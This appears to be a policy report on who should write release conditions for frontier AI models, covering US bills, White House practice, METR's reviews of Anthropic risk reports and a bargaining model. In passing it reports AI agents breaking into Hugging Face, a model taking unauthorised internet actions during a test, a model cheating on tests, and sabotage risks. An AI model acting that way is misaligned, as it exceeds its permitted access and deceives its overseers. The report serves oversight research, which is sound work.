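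Two of the dated promises are easy to check, because either a company has hired an auditor by 31 December or it hasn't. The controls have a much vaguer aim, which is to ensure that models do not enter digital systems "in unexpected ways". The White House's statement, as CNA quotes it, includes no test or pass mark for that phrase.

### Approval practice in December 2026

The Accord does not cover permission to release a model. Trump's executive order of 2 June had already created a separate, voluntary review before release. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that in late July the government was close to a final framework for these reviews. It was still unclear how a review would work, which models would count as frontier models and whether developers could really refuse. Those gaps matter more than the word "voluntary",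 because a developer that doesn't know the consequences of refusing will probably cooperate.

By then the administration was already deciding who could use the newest models, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official replied that the government does not provide approvals for AI releases by private companies. Both accounts could be accurate if officials accept or reject names on an access list without issuing a document called an approval, but the distinction would matter little to a customer left off the list.

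The practice seems to have continued. Hashim and colleagues wrote on 4 December that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. They made the remark in passing and gave no example, so it is weak evidence about how a review proceeds, but it fits the June cases and the CNBC report.

Approval most likely works through an informal system. Developers of the strongest models wait for officials to agree before a wide release, and officials can restrict early access, but no statute requires any of this. The drafting is the least visible part. Officials may write the limits themselves, or they may edit plans that developers bring to them, as OpenAI brought its launch plan for GPT-5.6. Checks include government tests of models' cyber abilities. If a developer released a model widely without agreement, the government could try export controls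 again, though their legality is still disputed.

### The bills before Congress

By early December, three bills proposed broad oversight of frontier AI: the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues, who favour strict rules, compare them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

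Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before release. An unapproved model could not be released, so the regulator could refuse a weak proposal without having to prove that the model posed an emergency. Private bodies called independent verification organisations would assess developers. Schiff had argued in September for independent monitors inside AI companies, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

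The Transformer comparison does not specify who would write the terms of a licence under MONITOR. The developer could propose terms in its application, the regulator could write its own, or the verification body could recommend some after its tests. A rule that the regulator must approve the model would allow any of these arrangements.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would give more of the drafting to the government. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November. In a release from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complains that companies currently "write their own rules". The government would set safety standards that models would have to meet. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before any deployment, including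 for internal use. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and breaches would bring civil penalties.

Even so, developers would keep some of the drafting. The draft still requires safety frameworks. It would also let CAISI require companies to "specify ... and adhere to bounds" on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. As Hashim and colleagues quote this clause, the company would write the figure after CAISI demanded one, so CAISI's control would depend on whether it could reject a generous figure. Another clause would let CAISI require "specified levels" of human oversight, but it is unclear from the quoted words who would specify them.

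The timing could also cause a problem, because the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, while most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. In the meantime, officials could halt a model before they had standards for allowing it back on the market. They would have to write those conditions case by case, much as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5.

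Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act leaves the most drafting to developers. She and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the original version in July 2026. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Trahan's office, describes a requirement that developers publish a report when they deploy a new or substantially changed model. The report would cover the model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments, so the developer would write the limits on use. The developer could remove passages to protect trade secrets or security. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license private bodies to check the largest developers.

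Under the July text, the penalty could reach $1 million per violation per day, while California's law caps it per violation. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In that case the secretary would write the restriction, since an emergency leaves the developer little time to draft one.

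Trahan published a summary of her revisions on 19 November. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the new version would keep stricter state laws, whereas the original would have barred states from imposing new substantive duties on developers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Hashim and colleagues note that the bill still contains no binding federal safety standards. Verifiers would therefore have no federal minimum to enforce, so the developer's own text would matter more than under the SAFE draft.

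A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act of Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would have the Department of Homeland Security write rules within 90 days of enactment. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and the department could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Penalties could reach 2 million dollars a day, or 20 million for defying an emergency order. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill defines a covered incident as one that happens outside structured testing, and it covers only systems that a company offers to others. Because of these definitions, the bill might not have covered a breach that OpenAI disclosed two days before the sponsors introduced it. In that breach, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, in July, but the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

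These bills are clearer about standard conditions than about conditions for a particular model. The SAFE draft has the government set the standards, and the Kill Switch Act assigns the rules to a department. Their published summaries do not describe a procedure in which one side proposes a remedy for a model that is nearly safe enough and the other side can amend it.

None of the bills was close to becoming law in early December. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January must be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, but Wiblin reports that there are not yet enough votes to override a presidential veto.

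### Anthropic's draft bill

Developers have also begun to draft legislation. In October 2026 Politico published a leaked bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill would require the government to get a court order to halt a model, which would protect the company from another letter like the one it received in June. A judge could also catch an order that was mistaken or impossible to carry out, but a dangerous model might stay in use until the hearing ended.

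Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. That argument depends partly on whether the government's existing powers are legally sound. If a court struck down the use of export controls against AI models, Anthropic's bill would give officials a slower but more secure power.

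The requirement for a court order leaves open who drafts the restrictions. In American courts, the side that asks for an order often submits a proposed draft, so the government would probably write the first version of any restriction. The developer could then object or propose a milder version, and the judge would decide.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a tougher plan on 30 November. Under the plan, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the government would have authority to block models that fail independent safety tests, evaluators would work inside companies with "employee-like access", and companies would have to meet mandatory safety thresholds before advancing their models further. He also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. This waiting period is a standard condition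 proposed by a developer, with a figure that anyone can check. Common Dreams' summary does not specify who would set the safety thresholds.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument and status | Who proposes the measures | Who decides | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93: law | Commission requests measures, or developer offers commitments | Commission | AI Office, or experts the Commission appoints | Fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |
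| California SB 53: law. Similar laws in New York (from January 2027) and Illinois | Developer, in its own framework | Developer | State authorities; in Illinois also independent auditors from 2028 | California: up to 1 million dollars per violation. New York: up to 1 million, then 3 million |
| US review before release: voluntary on paper | Unclear | Developer on paper; in practice probably federal officials | Federal testers | No stated penalty; export controls as a possible threat |
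| White House Accord: voluntary | Companies write the internal standards; who proposed the deadlines is unclear | Each company | Auditor the company hires; committee of its board | No legal penalty |
| MONITOR Act: proposed | Not specified in Transformer's comparison | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Independent verification organisations | Government can block the model |
| SAFE AI Act: discussion draft | Government sets standards; developer may write some limits | Commerce Department | Government evaluators inside the company | Civil penalties; Commerce Secretary can block release |
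| FRONTIER Act: proposed; penalties from the July text | Developer, in its published report | Developer, unless the Commerce Secretary intervenes | Licensed private verifiers | Up to 1 million dollars per violation per day; suspension in an emergency |
| AI Kill Switch Act: proposed | Department of Homeland Security, by rule | Department of Homeland Security | Department of Homeland Security, from incident reports | Up to 2 million dollars a day; 20 million for defying an emergency order |

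## What are the best arguments for the developer and for the reviewer?

Few people have argued directly about who should write the release conditions for a particular AI model. Most of the relevant arguments come from debates about safety cases, in which a developer argues that its own system is safe enough, and mandatory vetting, in which an outsider decides whether it is. People who trust the developer to write the conditions mostly cite its knowledge, while those who prefer the reviewer point to what the developer stands to gain.

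### The developer's knowledge of its system

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that as AI systems become more capable, it matters more that developers can explain why their systems are safe enough. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts these explanations into four categories. A developer might argue, for example, that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, or that the controls around the model are strong enough to prevent one.

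The conditions largely depend on which safety argument the developer makes. If the developer argues that the model can't cause harm, somebody has to test the model again whenever it becomes more capable. If the developer argues that controls prevent harm, the controls have to keep working after release. Whoever wrote the argument should know which facts it depends on, and many conditions are promises to keep one of those facts true.

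OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, applies the idea to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and automated graders score the results. OpenAI believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such training of a frontier model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one of OpenAI's guidelines is that graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise the model could learn to write reasoning that earns higher scores, which would make the reasoning less useful to staff who read it to catch misbehaviour. A drafter who had never run this kind of training might not think of such a rule.

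But outsiders have come up with similar rules. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, recommended in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* that Anthropic set aside some of its tests for unwanted behaviour and never tune a model against them. It gave much the same reason, that a model tuned to pass a test may pass it without having improved in general.

The developer's own knowledge also has gaps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff who used a new long-running model found failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before it restored limited access. It knew how to respond, but only after the model had misbehaved. Anthropic missed something simpler. It disclosed in August 2026 that for eleven months it had not run its biological-weapons filters on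 contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An outside drafter who didn't know how contractors used the models would probably have missed this too.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument. A developer can hardly show that its argument is defensible until someone else has challenged it, so even a developer that drafts well needs a capable reviewer.

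### Side effects, responsibility and speed

Before anyone imposes a safeguard, a developer can estimate how much computing power it will use and how much it will delay research. A reviewer who wrote "monitor everything" would not know either. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI extended its monitoring of models that use tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Tighter security also delayed research, and a significant number of jobs were still on hold in August while OpenAI moved them to safer systems.

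The reviewer could ask the developer for the figures, but a developer that dislikes a proposed safeguard has a reason to overstate its burden, and an outsider would struggle to check the estimate. The developer's figures are most credible when it has already borne the burden, as OpenAI had here. They also cover the burden on the company more completely than the burden on its customers. Anthropic, for example, published no error rate for its new Fable 5 filter.

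A developer that chose a measure also can't blame a regulator when the measure fails. OpenAI's guidelines are meant to hold individual managers responsible. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, describes a review by several senior managers, such as the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom could veto a training run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case and the response to any incident, and both would count in their performance reviews.

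All of these managers work for the company, which also sets their pay and can overrule or replace them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Different people draft and decide, but within the same organisation. A reviewer can also set a condition without removing the developer's responsibility. If the condition requires a filter to block 98 per cent of dangerous requests and leaves the design to the developer, the developer is still responsible if the filter fails. The argument that a reviewer's conditions remove this responsibility is much stronger when the reviewer prescribes the design.

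Speed may be the developer's best practical argument. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have critical cyber abilities, and within 12 days it had extended the new monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. METR took 52 days, from 6 March to 27 April, to review one section of an Anthropic risk report and deliver its final text. By then Anthropic had given partners an early version of Mythos, a stronger model that the review did not cover. Government can be slower still. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) supports mandatory vetting but warns that developers release frontier models every few months, while agencies such as the FDA can take years to act.

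OpenAI was fast partly because it needed nobody's consent. If a reviewer has to approve each revision, a developer that drafts quickly saves only part of the time. A developer can also weaken conditions quickly. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI considered its safety rules outdated and was rewriting them. The revision may well make the rules stricter, but OpenAI could use the same power to loosen them. Requiring the reviewer's consent is therefore worth some delay when a developer wants to loosen a condition, but much less when it wants to tighten one.

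### Management-based regulation

Regulators in other fields have let companies write their own safety plans for decades. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, give the practice its name and compare it with two older approaches. Applied to the filter against dangerous requests, the three would look like this:

| Approach | What the regulator writes | What the developer writes |
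|---|---|---|
| Technology-based | "Install this type of filter" | Very little |
| Performance-based | "Block 98 per cent of the dangerous requests in our test set" | The design of the filter |
| Management-based | "Identify how people could misuse the model, plan against it and keep records" | The list of dangers, the measures and often the targets |

In their 2001 working paper, Coglianese and Lazer describe the effect as a shift of discretion from the regulator to the company. Government still sets the public goal and gives general guidelines for judging the company's plan. In their 2003 article, which draws on food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, they find the approach most promising where the regulator has trouble measuring results and companies differ greatly.

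AI fits the first condition well, because nobody has an established measure of catastrophic risk. It fits the second less well, because only a handful of companies build frontier models, and they use broadly similar methods. A regulator could therefore study each company closely, which a food regulator with thousands of factories can't do. This weakens the case for leaving the whole text to the developer, but the regulator would still lack a good measure of the risk.

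Coglianese and Lazer conclude that the approach mixes public and private work far more than other forms of regulation do, because regulators must still intervene at several stages and "good management" is an ambiguous standard. Coglianese later studied the environmental record with Jennifer Nash, and their *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* finds that such strategies can yield positive results, but probably not results large or reliable enough to make them society's main approach. In *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, Coglianese and Nash describe the government as a "meta-regulator", which directs companies to regulate themselves but keeps the power to judge how well they do it.

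California's SB 53 has developers draft their own frameworks, but no official judges those frameworks. A supporter of management-based regulation, which combines developer drafting with official review, could therefore accept developer drafting and still object to the California law.

### The developer's stake in a lenient text

The most familiar argument for the reviewer is that the developer's incentives differ from society's. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safeguard costs a developer 10 million dollars a year and prevents an expected 50 million dollars of harm to other people. Without the safeguard, the developer would bear 5 million of that harm through lawsuits and lost customers. The safeguard therefore leaves society 40 million dollars better off but the developer 5 million worse off. A developer that drafts its own conditions will be tempted to leave it out, even if everyone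 at the company is honest.

Bias can also enter through the way a company collects evidence. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic used the survey to help decide whether the model fell under stricter internal safety rules. Five employees at first gave answers other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

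METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in this. One of the five had never directly answered the question. The survey's heading and wording could have nudged staff towards low answers. The lowest possible answer covered every probability below 50 per cent, so the survey would have recorded reassuring answers even if all 16 employees had thought there was a 40 per cent chance.

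METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It also agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests and the model's uneventful months in public use. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the original report. Anthropic's method could not easily have shown that the risk was higher.

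Reviewers have their own incentives. An official who allows a disaster will probably lose his job, while few people will notice the useful products he delayed. As an example of delay, Sexton cites the FDA's approval in June 2026 of a sunscreen ingredient that Europeans and Asians had used for years. If the safeguard in the earlier example cost 60 million dollars instead of 10 million, it would not be worth requiring, but a cautious official might still require it. A reviewer who depends on the developer's goodwill for access may instead write lenient conditions. Political appointees may want something unrelated to safety, which Sexton considers a serious danger of giving release decisions to the executive branch.

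The reviewer's main advantage is that it doesn't profit from the sale and its job includes considering harm to outsiders, though this doesn't make it neutral. This advantage matters most when the developer's customers are happy and the victims are strangers, as in a cyberattack. When a condition mainly burdens customers, for example by wrongly blocking their requests, the developer may well be the better advocate for the public.

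### Equal treatment of developers

A reviewer can write the same condition for every company, which no single developer can do. Sexton illustrates this with the suspension of Fable 5. He considers OpenAI's GPT-5.5 similar in ability, and asks whether officials would have issued the same order after a phone call about a jailbreak of that model. He wants a mandatory process partly so that such decisions don't depend on a company's relationship with the White House.

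His example also shows that reviewers don't automatically treat companies alike, since the government wrote the Fable 5 order for one company. Equal treatment requires standard conditions, or at least a duty to explain why two similar models got different terms.

OpenAI has made a version of the same argument. The company put itself at a competitive disadvantage in 2026 by pausing training of its most capable models, without knowing whether its rivals applied comparable standards. At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common safety standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. Companies would have to prove they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross a set level of capability. OpenAI says such standards would spare careful companies a competitive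 disadvantage. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, had already called for mandatory national requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026).

If each company writes its own conditions, the company with the strictest conditions loses time and customers to the others. All of them might prefer a strict common rule to a lenient one and still write lenient conditions for themselves. This is a good reason for a body above the companies to set a common minimum, but a weaker reason for that body to write the first draft, because an industry group could write it and a regulator could amend it. However, a group of today's leading companies could write a standard that newcomers can't afford to meet.

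### Terms that an outsider can check

A reviewer that expects to run a test has a reason to specify one it can run, while a developer has less reason to do so, especially under a law such as SB 53.

OpenAI's November proposal illustrates the problem. It would base the capability levels mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, combined with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that the measure misses some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether a condition based on those figures had been met, however precise it was. The proposal also doesn't specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what role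 governments would play.

Independence gives a reviewer a motive to write checkable terms, but the reviewer can still lack the skill to do so. Lutnick's reported commitments for Anthropic were vaguer than much of what developers publish about themselves, and his order of 12 June demanded something that Anthropic could not do. Developers sometimes write rules that are easy to check. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the responsible approach at present is to train frontier models with no live internet access. An inspector with access to the computers could test that in an afternoon.

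### What METR recommended and what Anthropic adopted

METR's reviews show in unusual public detail what happens when an outsider comments on a developer's safety text. Anthropic writes a risk report arguing that the danger from its models is low, and METR examines the argument. In the first exchange, in 2025, Anthropic gave METR the full text, including passages it withheld from the public, and Anthropic (2025) says it made further edits in response to the reviews. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) followed in October.

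On 11 February 2026, Anthropic sent METR its report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, meaning harmful actions the model might take on its own, such as inserting hidden flaws in code. METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points and sent a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic then revised its report, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. The review of the section on automated research followed a similar process, although METR published that review before Anthropic had made the expected changes.

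| What METR asked for | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| State which abilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally as claims that somebody could test | Revised the report; METR withdrew this objection but still found too few testable predictions about long tasks |
| Stop treating reinforcement learning as nearly the only source of dangerous goals | Revised the report; METR withdrew the objection |
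| Restore an assumption from the 2025 report that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale | Had not restored it in the revised version |
| Monitor close to 100 per cent of the use of Claude Code, its programming tool, instead of 10 per cent | METR's review records no response |
| Replace the survey of 16 employees with stricter tests of dangerous abilities | METR's review records no response |
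| Correct the claim that no survey participant thought the model met the threshold | METR expected a correction |

The documented changes are to the argument, and METR's reviews don't record whether Anthropic also changed its practices. Some changes in practice would have taken longer than three weeks, so their absence from the reviews is weak evidence that Anthropic rejected them. METR's advice on monitoring is already much like a draft condition, with a measure and a rough figure. It has no deadline or penalty because METR can't impose either.

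A reviewer can catch an assumption that the developer has left out. Anthropic had argued that a Claude model was unlikely to sabotage another AI company. That argument is much weaker if such a company uses Claude widely with poorer safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 report said its conclusion depended on no other AI company doing this, but the new report left that out. Anthropic may have overlooked it, and METR noticed because it had read both reports.

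Government testers have had a different role, finding problems while the developer designs the response. On 4 August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* lists changes the company made in the month after this and another incident, and mentions a planned independent review by METR. Anthropic also designed the repair of Fable 5, though in that case Amazon found the weakness.

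### Whether access closes the knowledge gap

The developer's best argument is much weaker if the reviewer gets enough access. METR's experience suggests that access quickly gives a reviewer some of the knowledge it lacks. In several cases, METR dropped or downgraded an objection after Anthropic explained something privately. One objection was about whether Anthropic's training tasks rewarded models for seeking power. Anthropic shared the results of an automated scan of those tasks, admitted that the scan had failed for 4 per cent of them, and described how staff had checked the rest by hand. METR then downgraded the issue from significant to minor.

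METR also knew things that were not in Anthropic's report. In its own tests it had found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, though it warned that it had run the two sets of tests differently. It had also learned from its trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity to distrust what people say about how AI affects their work. An outside reviewer that sees many models can build up this kind of knowledge, while a developer mostly sees its own models.

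However, METR learned only what Anthropic chose to share or METR thought to ask about. OpenAI has announced similar access for outside assessors, who will examine its safety cases and safeguards during training and after release. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, its principles include questions that both sides agree in advance and access limited by law, security and intellectual property. These limits are understandable, but they could prevent an assessor from learning about something like the contractor chats.

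A reviewer drafting conditions before release would also have less evidence. In both 2026 reviews, METR relied partly on the fact that Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks or months without a major incident. Without that record, the reviewer would have to demand more from the developer, write stricter conditions or admit to being less sure.

Testing is also better at finding failures than remedies. A tester can show that a filter misses 5 per cent of dangerous requests without knowing whether to retrain it, add a second one or change the model. With good access, a reviewer can probably specify the required result and the test for it, but the developer will usually know more about how to achieve it.

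### The reviewer's staff and money

Sexton puts CAISI's budget at 15 million dollars and says this is too little for it to assess models systematically. He takes the figure from IFP, a think tank, so it may not match the official accounts. He wants Congress to provide at least 100 million dollars a year, a sum that the America First Policy Institute and an early draft of what became the FRONTIER Act also proposed.

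A budget of 15 million dollars would not let CAISI run many tests on the scale of OpenAI's. OpenAI used 700,000 hours of processor time to attack GPT-5.6's safeguards. At an assumed price of 2 dollars an hour, that would cost 1.4 million dollars, or about 9 per cent of CAISI's budget, for one kind of test on one model. If the budget were actually twice as large, the share would still be nearly 5 per cent, and neither figure includes salaries.

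Reviewers' lack of resources is usually given as a reason to let developers draft the conditions, and American aviation regulators have long let employees of manufacturers such as Boeing do part of the regulators' certification work. But writing a condition costs little compared with testing a model, and a few good specialists could draft terms for every frontier release in a year. Most of the money is spent on finding out whether a term is sensible and whether the developer complies, which a reviewer has to do whoever wrote the term. If CAISI can't afford to test a filter, for example, it will have as much trouble judging a condition Anthropic drafted as one it drafted itself.

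Lack of money is therefore a weaker reason for choosing who should draft than it first appears. It is still a reason to use standard conditions, which a small staff can write once and reuse, and to make the developer pay for the tests, provided the developer doesn't choose the testers.

### Reviewers who judge their own work

A reviewer who wrote a remedy may not be able to judge it fairly, a problem accountants call the self-review threat. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars the auditor of a listed American company from keeping the company's books or designing its financial information systems. An auditor that did this work and found a mistake in it would have to report its own error.

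The same could happen with an AI safeguard. Suppose a government institute tells a developer to install a particular kind of filter, and tests six months later show that the filter fails. The institute now has a reason to choose an easier test or blame the way the developer installed the filter, while the developer can say it followed instructions. Both would then benefit from calling the filter a success.

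The danger is smaller if the reviewer specifies only the required result. A teacher who sets an exam can mark it fairly because the pupil wrote the answers. But the reviewer may still defend a poor test because it wrote the test. For example, if an attacker uses a method that the hidden test set doesn't cover, the institute that compiled the set will be slow to admit that the set was inadequate. A second body could audit the test, at additional cost.

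METR faced a mild form of the problem when Anthropic revised its report to meet METR's objections, because METR then had to judge a text it had helped to improve. It published reviews of both versions and recommends that readers refer to the review of the original. It also lists the objections it withdrew, so anybody can see what the exchange changed. A public reviewer could take the same precautions with little effort.

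If the developer both drafts the conditions and does the checking, it has the same conflict in a worse form. The survey of 16 employees came from a company assessing its own model under its own rules. So the self-review problem is mainly a reason to separate drafting from checking. It is a reason not to let the reviewer draft only if no other competent body can do the checking.

### Reviewers paid by developers

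Sexton reports that the main argument for the independent verification organisations proposed in Congress is that private companies working for AI laboratories would balance oversight against the commercial pressure to move quickly. They might also protect the process from political interference. He warns that badly designed ones could become rubber stamps because the laboratories would pay them. He also points out that the FRONTIER Act doesn't require anybody, public or private, to decide before release whether to block a model. A verifier under that bill might find a serious weakness and still have no approval to attach a condition to.

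A reviewer can be independent even if the developer pays its fee. Drug companies pay fees to the FDA, but they can't seek U.S. approval from a more lenient agency. The conflict of interest arises when the developer can also choose the reviewer, end the contract or restrict what the reviewer publishes. A law could keep the fee and remove those powers, for example by having the regulator assign a reviewer to each developer for a fixed term.

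A developer can hold such powers over a reviewer however the reviewer is paid. While METR and Anthropic were piloting their reviews, Anthropic could veto publication. METR disclosed this and said it wanted to limit the company's control to removing sensitive information. Anthropic used its editorial power lightly in 2026. METR rephrased one minor point in the sabotage review and reported no redactions in the later review, even though it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

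This is encouraging, but readers can't see a review that a company has vetoed. Anthropic reduced that problem by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would at least have asked questions if no review had appeared. METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion both times in 2026, so publishing the reviews did the company little harm. The harder test will come when a reviewer concludes that a model is too dangerous to release and the developer disagrees.

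Anthropic can also decide whether to have a review at all. In its 2026 policy, the company promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public outside review of its risk reports, as the blog thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A reviewer that fears not being invited back may soften a condition or never propose it. A legal right of access would remove much of that pressure and would probably do more for a reviewer's independence than changing who pays for the review.

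## Does writing the first draft change the outcome?

The developer's knowledge and the reviewer's independence affect an approval only if the drafter can influence the final text. Economists and political scientists have studied that influence since the 1970s, mainly in local budgets and legislatures. In their models, a drafter gains a lot if the other side can only accept or refuse the text, and little or nothing if the other side can freely rewrite it. What happens if the text is refused can matter as much as who drafts it.

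### Drafts that the other side can only accept or refuse

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied towns where officials propose a budget and residents vote yes or no. The officials want to spend as much as possible. Residents can't propose a different figure, so they compare the officials' budget with a fallback set by law, such as last year's spending or none at all. The officials can therefore ask for the largest sum that a majority likes at least as much as the fallback, and that sum grows as the fallback gets worse.

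Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. In a standard cost-benefit analysis, the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one, provided the new one is worth building. But voters with a crumbling bridge will approve a much more expensive replacement than voters with a sound one, because if they refuse, they keep the bridge they have. Romer and Rosenthal also reach the surprising result that most voters may be better off if officials can levy some tax without asking them, because the voters then have a tolerable budget to fall back on and the officials can't threaten them with no service at all.

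Oregon's school budgets offered a possible test. The amount a district could raise without a vote depended on a base figure from 1916, increased by 6 per cent a year, so similar districts could have very different fallback budgets. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that districts with a low base would spend more, but they were still developing the test when they published.

### A worked example with a safeguard

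Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safeguard's strength runs from 0 (none) to 10. The developer wants 2, the reviewer wants 8, and each dislikes a result in proportion to its distance from that ideal. If they don't agree on a text, the system isn't released. The reviewer considers that as bad as a safeguard of strength 4, and the developer considers it as bad as one of strength 9. Each side accepts any text it considers at least as good as no release.

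If the fallback is no release:

- The developer drafts. The reviewer accepts anything within 4 points of 8, so any strength from 4 upwards. The developer picks the acceptable strength closest to 2, which is 4.
- The reviewer drafts. The developer accepts anything within 7 points of 2, so any strength up to 9. The reviewer can write its ideal, 8.

If the fallback is release without conditions, or strength 0:

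- The developer drafts. Strength 0 is 8 points from the reviewer's ideal, so the reviewer prefers any safeguard to none. The developer writes its ideal, 2.
- The reviewer drafts. Strength 0 is only 2 points from the developer's ideal, so the developer accepts nothing above 4. The reviewer writes 4.

| Fallback | Developer drafts, reviewer accepts or refuses | Reviewer drafts, developer accepts or refuses | Developer drafts, reviewer may amend freely |
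|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Release without conditions | 2 | 4 | 4 |

In this example, a reviewer gets 4 if it can block the release but leaves the drafting to the developer, and also if it drafts the conditions but can't block the release. The veto and the right to draft are therefore worth the same to the reviewer here.

A milder fallback reduces the drafter's advantage. Suppose a failed negotiation leads to a limited release to vetted customers, which is as bad for the reviewer as strength 6 and as bad for the developer as strength 7. The developer's draft then yields 6 and the reviewer's yields 7, so the choice of drafter changes the result by 1 point instead of 4. The same thing happened in Romer and Rosenthal's tax example, where a tolerable fallback removed most of the officials' threat.

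The drafter also has to know what the other side will accept. Suppose the developer thinks the reviewer's minimum is either 4 or 6. A draft of 6 is safe and leaves the developer 4 points from its ideal. A draft of 4 leaves it 2 points away if the reviewer accepts and 7 points away if the reviewer refuses. The developer should risk the weaker draft only if it thinks the chance of acceptance is above 60 per cent. A reviewer may therefore gain by keeping its minimum secret, but sometimes the developer will offer 4, the reviewer will refuse, and both sides will miss a deal they would have preferred.

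### When the reviewer may amend

The last column of the table shows the results if the reviewer can change the developer's draft and the developer must then accept the new text or take the fallback. The reviewer changes 4 to 8 with a veto and 2 to 4 without one. These results are the same as if the reviewer had written the draft, because whoever makes the last offer has the advantage.

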